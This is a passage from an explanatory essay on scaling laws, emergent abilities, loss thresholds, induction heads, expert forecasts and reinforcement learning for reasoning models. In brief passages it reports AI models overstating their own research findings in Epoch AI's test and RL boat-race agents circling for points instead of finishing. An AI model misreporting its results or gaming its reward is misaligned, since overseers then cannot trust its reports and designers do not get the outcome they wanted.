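That is ten billion times the resources. With the 2020 exponent for computation, 0.05, the factor is 10²⁰. They conclude that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science at any affordable price. They cite GPT-4.5, which cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o but, in their view, was not substantially better at mathematics or science.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the loss can fall to zero. A tenth of Chinchilla's loss is 0.197, far below the floor of 1.82, so no amount of computation would reach it. Reaching it is also unnecessary, since a model can be uncertain whether a sentence will start with "Water boils at" or "The boiling point of water is" without being wrong about water. The exponents are small partly because of the same assumption. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that leaving out the floor makes the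 fitted exponents far too small.

The corrected formula allows a fairer calculation, in which making both shortfalls ten times smaller takes 750 times the parameters and 540 times the tokens, or about 400,000 times the computation. Starting from Chinchilla, that is 2.4 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 500 times the largest current training runs and a little over twice what one forecast expects by 2030. It would also take about 760 trillion tokens, more than the whole estimated stock of web text, so on these numbers text would run out before computation does. The returns therefore diminish steeply, and Coveney and Succi are right that they are poor by the standards of simulation, but the required increase in computation is far smaller than a factor of 10²⁰.

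In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) answer the objection about the floor, which they call a pedestal. They accept that the part above the pedestal may fall with an exponent of about 1/3, but point out that the pedestal makes up more of the total as a model grows, so the total falls ever more slowly and its effective exponent drops below 0.1. This is true, but it isn't enough to support the argument, because an almost perfect model would also have an effective exponent of almost zero, since it would have almost nothing left to learn.

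They also offer a theoretical reason for small exponents. Suppose a model approximates a smooth function by dividing a d-dimensional space into N small cubes and fitting a flat piece in each. The side of each cube is proportional to 1/N^(1/d), and the squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the side, which gives an exponent of 4/d. They estimate that d is around 100 for language models, so the exponent would be 0.04. But they describe 4/d as a lower bound, so the exponent could be larger, and the fitted value for the part of the loss above the floor is about 0.35.

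The other large assumption is that loss measures error in the answers. Coveney and Succi concede that this is "not entirely correct", and that slight mistakes in predicting the next word often don't matter. Suppose the assumption does hold for scientific calculations, and a model's mistakes fall in proportion to the loss above the floor. A calculation of 1,000 steps, with one mistake per 1,000 steps on average, would come out right 37% of the time. Making mistakes ten times rarer would raise that to 90%, but would take 400,000 times the computation. This is a serious worry for anyone who hopes to get reliability from pretraining alone.

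Coveney and Succi's remedy is to build in more knowledge of each problem's structure, which Sutton's lesson warns against. Their argument assumes the method stays the same, so it leaves out other options, such as training models to reason at length. It also leaves out checking a model's answers. If a program can reject every wrong proof, a model that finds a correct one once in a hundred attempts can still produce reliable results.

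## Whether new abilities appear as models grow

As models grow, their loss falls smoothly, but their scores on particular tasks may not rise smoothly. On some tasks, models of several sizes do no better than guessing, and then a larger one does much better. Researchers call an ability that appears this way emergent. If scale produces such abilities without warning, critics can't safely use the mistakes of today's models to predict the mistakes of larger ones.

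### Where scores left chance level

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of cases from earlier tests, mostly of models that received a few solved examples in the prompt. For each task, they recorded the scale at which a model family first did clearly better than chance:

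| Task | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

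A model can score above chance on a task without mastering it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives three-digit addition scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

Some techniques also helped only once models were large enough. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved its results only above about 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved one with 68 billion.

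Wei and colleagues inferred that further scaling might add more abilities, and that the best candidates for these were tasks no model could yet do. They didn't think an ability required a particular model size. The 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, did not, even though those two were more than twice its size. Better training data may be the reason.

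They also noticed that on six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores hadn't changed. This finding became the centre of the dispute.

### How smooth progress can look like a leap

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

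| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the second and third rows, accuracy per step improves by less than a fifth, but the success rate rises more than fivefold.

The same calculation connects the jumps to the scaling laws. A model with a given loss on a token assigns the right token a probability of e^(−loss). If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right, then

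accuracy ≈ e^(−L × loss)

The last three rows of the table correspond to losses of 0.223, 0.051 and 0.010 per step. A smoothly falling loss can therefore produce a score that stays near zero and then climbs steeply. With longer answers, the climb comes later and is steeper.

Small tests make new abilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model that gets each step right half the time completes about one in a thousand ten-step tasks. On a test of 100 such tasks, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero, so it looks as if it can't do them at all.

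Multiple-choice scoring has a similar problem, because it depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. Suppose the right option's probability rises from 30% in a smaller model to 36% in a larger one, while the leading wrong option's falls from 35% to 32%. The change is small, but the score for that question goes from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. As the models grew, performance on the longer answers jumped when the whole answer had to be right, but performance improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of corrections each answer needed. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance.

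They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests on which many of the claimed abilities had been reported. Two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that researchers had labelled by hand. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, the model's jumps disappeared. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

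The 92% is the share of jumps that appeared under those two rules, though people often read it as the share that vanished. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore answers only where they had access to the models or their outputs. The arithmetic and LaMDA results are the stronger evidence, because there the researchers changed the scoring but kept the same answers.

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate, because a program with nine correct steps and one wrong one may be useless. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls that he had to correct earlier coding models too often for them to save him time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first model he had used in Anthropic's coding tool whose default result was generally right. A gradual gain in reliability could produce this experience of a sudden leap.

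Even when loss falls smoothly as models grow, some scores are hard to predict. Researchers turn a model's loss into multiple-choice accuracy through a series of calculations, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that these steps weaken the link with scale. One step compares the right option with the wrong ones, so a forecaster also needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

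### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues suspected that model size was the wrong measure to plot performance against. A smaller model trained on more text can beat a larger one, as Chinchilla beat Gopher. The researchers trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks.

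Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tasks, including reading comprehension and common sense, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve.

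To check whether the scoring method explained this, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with two smoother measures. The probability that models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement didn't reflect any knowledge of the answers.

For example, suppose a model gives option A 70% on every question and each of the other three 10%, while the right answers are spread evenly over the four options. Its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. If it learns only to give every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it still does no better than chance at identifying the right answers. So the Brier score can improve smoothly during a period when a model learns nothing about the subject. This weakens the general case for using that score, but it doesn't show that LaMDA's smooth improvement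 happened this way.

Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. In symbols, with performance measured above chance,

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f(L) rises as the loss falls. Their curves bend at the threshold but don't leap, because performance climbs gradually afterwards. That is enough to defeat a forecaster who has only models from the flat part.

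The evidence is narrower than the definition. The researchers used the smoother scores only on the two exams, not on the mathematics problems, where a model must get a chain of steps right. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens. They add that larger models may not reveal further thresholds.

In November 2026 the idea of a threshold reappeared at a much larger scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the pretraining losses of the company's models and proposed that developers use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to a summary by overfeed.news (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

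OpenAI measured these losses on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, so they are not comparable with Du and colleagues' figure of 2.2. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

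Pachocki's figures are consistent with a threshold, but also with other explanations. A proof is either right or wrong, so steady gains in accuracy per step could make successful proofs appear suddenly. Training after pretraining is another possible cause. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, among other things. Comparing only the base models would separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, but the published losses don't include that comparison.

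### Same size, same data, different outcome

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models of each size, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

Zhao and colleagues took small networks that had learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The proportion of networks that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew.

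A jump can appear by luck when the random seed affects whether a network succeeds. Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 45% to 70% across three network sizes. The average score then rises steadily, from 22% to 43% to 65%. But a researcher who trains one network of each size might get two failures and then a success, and report scores of 5%, 5% and 90%. Another researcher using different seeds might report no jump.

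The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure based on loss, so scoring alone doesn't explain it. They also found that networks with fewer than three layers never handled the longer numbers, and that successful ones appeared abruptly at three layers. This minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU they took existing Qwen2.5 models and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, 80 times for each setting. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around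 25% or higher.

A model can score below chance only if it doesn't give valid answers. Much of this split therefore reflects whether a model has learned to answer with one of the offered letters, rather than whether it knows law or history. The same might be true of some jumps on MMLU in ordinary models. Answer format is unlikely to explain all of Du and colleagues' threshold, because their models improved from the start on a reading test with a similar format, and didn't improve on mathematics problems without answer options until they reached the same loss.

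### What changes inside a model

Researchers can also look for a sudden change inside the network. The best-studied case is the induction head, a type of attention head. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head selects which earlier words to use. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Doctor Okafor" and "Doctor" comes up again, the induction head raises the probability of "Okafor".

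*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form within a short period of training, during which models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The change didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it happened in the same way on a different dataset. In a passage from a Harry Potter novel, the models became worse at predicting a word when it broke an earlier pattern, as would be expected if they had started copying from earlier text.

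Later experiments on small models tie the drop in loss more closely to induction heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to choose the right one of two labels in its prompt. It first learned to pick one of the two at random, then jumped to 99.99% accuracy as the induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small network's learning with 19 numbers. Three of them formed an induction head, and their growth drove the drop in loss. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the network learned in much the same way.

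An average can hide such changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) separates the loss into components and finds sudden improvements on particular grammatical constructions, even where the ordinary loss curves are smooth. This fits Michaud and colleagues' account, in which many separately learned skills combine to produce a smooth curve.

But these jumps all happen during the training of one model, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) connect the two in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. The tasks included continuing a string that had begun to repeat, and completing a sentence such as "Anna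 and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to" with the right name.

A model's probability for the right word stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Since probability is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused this jump. Its timing varied with the random seed, and some small models never learned to continue the string. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, and larger models generally learned it earlier. If training stops at a fixed point, an ability that models learn at random times, but generally earlier when they are larger, will seem to appear as models grow.

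Baherwani and colleagues then tested the cause by taking the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy saved just after a jump and imposing them on the copy saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing ability, so the earlier copy mainly lacked the right attention patterns. They chose those heads by how much each one helped on the same prompt, so the result doesn't show that the same heads would be enough for other prompts.

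Results on an artificial task support their explanation. A network received 16 bits and had to output 16 more, each depending on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of 1s. Its loss stayed level and then dropped each time it found the right three bits for another output. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

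These models are very small and the tasks are simple. What a head does when it copies a name is much simpler than solving a legal problem, and no one has traced the jump on MMLU to a comparable mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the workings of networks, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers don't yet know which of the others reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

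### The scientific meaning of emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides misuse the word "emergent". In physics and the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole can predict what will happen without tracking every part, whether or not the property appears suddenly. For example, an engineer can describe water by its pressure and flow and ignore the positions of its molecules.

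They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- A rapid change, like the freezing of water, does the same.
- The system forms compressed representations and makes use of them.
- It finds a small set of building blocks that can encode many regularities.
- Abilities gained on one task help with different ones.

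A higher score alone satisfies none of these. Krakauer and colleagues compare a sudden rise in a score to a program that works only once someone has written its last loop. The program goes from failing to working, but nobody would call the result emergent. They add that the more information language already contains about the world, the weaker the claim of emergence, since training may copy that information into the model. Pearl explains ChatGPT's causal answers in much the same way.

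The small network with 19 numbers comes close to meeting Krakauer and colleagues' standard. Three numbers describe the mechanism that drives its improvement, and a person can state in a sentence what that mechanism does. Krakauer and colleagues accept one case in an image network, whose internal encoding reorganised as its performance changed. For large language models, they consider the evidence suggestive but incomplete.

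They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities, but it can't adapt its method for one problem to solve another. In their view, intelligence means finding a few compact ideas and reusing them by analogy across many problems. The inverse square law, for example, applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. They see little reason to expect this kind of intelligence from systems trained mainly to do well on more and more tests.

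A model could fail this demanding definition and still predict the effects of actions correctly. A patient who needs to know whether a drug will work has no reason to care how compactly the model stores the answer. But compactness matters for new cases. A model that has stored a thousand separate facts about drugs may be unable to predict the effects of a drug that nobody has tried, whereas one that has learned how a class of drugs acts can make a reasoned guess.

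### What the dispute decides

The dispute matters most for forecasting. If a jump comes from how the task is scored, a developer can measure small models' accuracy on each step of the task and extrapolate to larger models. If it comes from chance differences between training runs, the developer needs several runs to estimate the probability of success. If it depends on a mechanism that small models haven't yet formed, their scores may not predict it at all, and the developer would have to look for early signs inside the network.

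The claim that scale adds nothing fails whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually. Schaeffer himself said in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, "With bigger models, you get better performance". He doubts only that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. A model whose accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.99 goes from failing most ten-step tasks to completing most of them, even if the improvement is gradual.

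Critics can also be wrong to treat a flat score as a limit on what larger models can do. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test when given one solved example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training goal might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change to either.

Wei and colleagues warn, however, that some abilities may never appear, particularly those needed for tasks very unlike anything in the training data.

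The evidence on both sides also largely omits causal reasoning. A model can add numbers, unscramble words or continue a repeated string without working out what would happen if someone changed something. MMLU covers subjects where causes matter, such as medicine, but a model can answer many of its questions by recalling facts. Even a real sudden rise on any of these tests would not show whether the model could tell a drug that cures patients from one that doctors happen to give to patients who would have recovered anyway.

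## The view that scale is necessary but not enough

Many researchers doubt that scaling will produce general intelligence but accept that it has achieved a great deal. They include Yann LeCun, David Silver, Ilya Sutskever, Gary Marcus and Demis Hassabis, who disagree about what else a general intelligence would need. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates two questions that people often treat as one: whether scaling will keep producing gains, and whether those gains will amount to general intelligence.

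### What each would add

LeCun objects to what language models learn from and to what they predict. In early 2025, while still at Meta, he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel of the next frame, including the exact ripples in a glass of water that somebody is carrying. JEPA compresses each frame into a list of numbers and predicts only the next list. In symbols, training minimises

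‖g(f(now), action) − f(next)‖²

where f compresses a frame and g predicts the next list, with the action included when the model has to plan. The ripples can drop out, while the position of the glass should stay. There is a loophole, because an f that returned the same numbers for every frame would make prediction perfect and useless, so the training method has to rule that out.

According to Transformer, LeCun also wants a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons elsewhere. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 has already moved specific objects on command without having seen them before.

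Taking actions matters more than watching video for learning causes. The three coin models from Pearl's argument would be as hard to tell apart on film as they are in a table. Film of people cooking shows actions and their results, but the cooks choose their actions for reasons that may not be visible on film, as the expert did with the prize and the frog. *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, similarly argues in its chapter on robots that passive agents typically learn correlations, while agents with bodies can test and revise causal models. It adds that a body is enough for this but not strictly necessary.

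LeCun's route would also need scale. The head of the world-model company Odyssey told the publication Transformer that today's world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Google's Genie 3 can keep a simulated world going for only a few minutes, and an agent inside it can do little beyond walking and jumping. First-person video is so scarce that companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

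Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, wants to do without human data. His AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without examples of human games, and beat Stockfish, the program that grandmasters train against. He expects language models to keep succeeding, but his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, which has raised over $1 billion, is trying to build systems that get their intelligence from experience.

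Chess suits this method unusually well because a program can easily play millions of games and the rules determine who won. In other domains, a designer has to define what counts as winning, and that definition can fail to capture what the designer wants. In an early OpenAI experiment, researchers rewarded agents for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, and the agents drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing. A system that was not trained on human text also has less information about what its designers meant.

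Sutskever, who made the argument about the detective novel, now calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He would keep using large computers while looking for new ideas. This is consistent with his earlier argument, because perfect prediction might require understanding even if improving prediction further takes too many resources to be the best way to achieve understanding.

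In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus grants that scaling "may well be better than anything else we currently have", but he thinks the resulting systems will never be reliable enough. He would add world models, causal reasoning and neurosymbolic methods, which join a neural network to a system that manipulates explicit symbols by rule. For example, a network that works out 48,317 × 2,906 from learned patterns may get a digit wrong, but a program that applies the rules of multiplication gets the right answer for numbers of any length. A language model that uses a calculator is already a simple neurosymbolic system, but Marcus wants developers to go further and learn from how people reason and represent concepts.

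He also cites studies in which most companies saw little return on generative AI. That is weak evidence for his case, because a firm can fail to profit from a capable tool.

Hassabis would add the least to scaling. He gives even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. His view is hard to test, because a new training method could count as either a big idea or an innovation on existing techniques. Other large developers are also hedging. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures.

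### What surveys of researchers asked

The survey critics cite most often comes from the same AAAI report, published in March 2025. Its 475 respondents rated how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

Fortune presented the result as support for LeCun, but he was talking about language models. The survey's phrase "current AI approaches" also covers reinforcement learning, robotics and everything else in use at the time. Taken literally, the respondents' answers were more pessimistic than LeCun's view, because someone who expected existing world models to succeed with enough scale could have answered "likely". Many respondents may still have had language models in mind.

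The number of people behind the 76% is also uncertain. Respondents could choose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Only 31% answered those on robots, and AAAI warns that this group selected itself. If the questions on general intelligence worked the same way, the 76% is based on fewer than 475 people's answers. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning had only just appeared. The Decoder reports that about 60% of respondents expected human-like reasoning to need a large symbolic component, which favours Marcus.

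Later publications address different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses on the risks and benefits of AI, collected in summer 2024, before the AAAI report came out. One respondent's greatest worry was that people fail to see that "current AI is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods", which summarises the regression argument.

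The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent answers, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050. The definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the definition leaves out physical work, the forecast could come true while the robots LeCun describes still struggled to load a dishwasher. It is also compatible with the AAAI result, because an expert who names 2050 may expect new ideas in the 24 years before then.

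The same experts underestimated near-term progress. They forecast that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

### The record by December 2026

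On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that all the steps were valid.

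MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the work. He began in a simpler setting and steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a key suggestion near the end. His account divides the credit between them, whereas headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) give it all to AI.

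Progress on paid work has also been fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The top score rose sixteenfold in about a year, but the agent still fell short of the professional on most projects.

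Models did much worse at research without a known answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

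This is one task, and the proof still counts as evidence despite its results. Lean can check an argument without an experiment, but a researcher has to try a new training method to find out whether it works. Trying one costs money and may give a noisy result, so choosing what to try matters more than it does with proofs.

### Learning from checked attempts

Each of these systems adds reinforcement learning, room to write long chains of reasoning, and tools to a base model, and Claude also had a mathematician to guide it. Any of these additions might explain a particular result.

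Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the largest change to what a model learns from, because it tests what the model's own choices lead to. Here is a simple version, for a maths problem with a known answer:

1. The model writes eight attempts, picking each word according to its own probabilities.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
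3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The training program adjusts the model to make the words of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable.
5. The adjusted model writes the next attempts.

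In step 4, the adjustment raises

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × log P(attemptᵢ | problem)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average. If every weight were 1 and the attempts were passages from the web, this would be the pretraining objective. The arithmetic therefore stays close to regression, but the model now produces its own data and a check decides which parts of it to reinforce.

The method has two weaknesses. The reward covers the whole attempt, so one slip at the end of a long solution lowers the probability of its good steps too. And if all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model seems able to learn only from problems it can already solve sometimes.

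### Whether the training creates abilities or draws them out

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this limit at Tsinghua University. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

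1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves A 10% of the time and B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B:

| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model solves more problems if it gets enough attempts.

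The Tsinghua team found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one run, training raised the share of training problems solved on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

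Lucky guesses could have produced some of this. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would find the right answer 64% of the time. The team therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. It had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in a school set and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear AIME case. The pattern also held for programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

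The team concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't add new ways of reasoning. In a further check of only two AIME problems, the base model gave high probability to the solutions its trained version wrote, which supports this conclusion. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did better. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its base version however many attempts each was allowed. Distillation of this kind is next-token prediction on written reasoning, so here regression widened what a model could do, which learning from its own attempts had not done. That makes regression harder to dismiss. However, the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how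 the teacher acquired its ways of reasoning.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much more training would change the result. Quadrupling the number of attempts per problem during training helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both models were given enough attempts in testing. The researchers suggest that models may need better ways to explore, or tasks in which they act over many turns and see the results.

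A reply from June 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base version if training moves from easier tasks to harder ones. The arithmetic shows why this could work. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. A group of eight attempts then almost never contains a success, and the model learns nothing. If the trainer supplies the first 17 steps, the model completes the last three once in eight attempts, and a group of eight has a 66% chance of containing a success. As the model improves, the trainer can supply fewer steps. If its accuracy reaches 95% per step, it will solve the whole problem unaided 36% of the time.

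AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can go far beyond its starting point. An untrained network wouldn't play master-level chess in any realistic number of attempts. But in self-play its opponent is exactly as strong as it is, so it wins about as often as it loses and always has something to learn from. Self-play gets harder as the network improves, while a fixed list of maths problems doesn't. This may explain much of the difference between AlphaZero and the models in the Tsinghua experiments.

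It is also hard to say when an ability is "new", because a language model gives every string of words some probability, so with enough attempts a base model would eventually write any proof. The Tsinghua team acknowledges this, and answers that its base models succeeded within about a thousand attempts, which is a practical number. That answer is fair for competition problems but doesn't carry over to long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps, a model that gets each step right half the time finishes about once in 10³⁰ attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes in 37% of attempts. For practical purposes, drawing out an ability that the base model shows so rarely is the same as creating it.

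### More training or more time to think

Toby Ord has compared the returns to reinforcement learning with the returns to letting a model reason for longer. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation for reasoning raised o1's score on AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much computation. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

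Ord combines these figures with others' estimates for pretraining and concludes that a hundredfold increase in pretraining gives roughly the same gain as a thousandfold increase in reasoning time or a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. The last figure is so large partly because a model in reinforcement learning may write thousands of words before a check marks the result right or wrong, whereas pretraining corrects it at every word. These ratios are approximate because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axes of the o1 charts.

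Ord also found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning, and less of it from better answers of the same length. Reinforcement learning had taught the models to make use of about 30 times as many words. This makes it even harder to divide the credit between training and extra reasoning time, because training produced the ability to use that time, but the user pays for it on every question.

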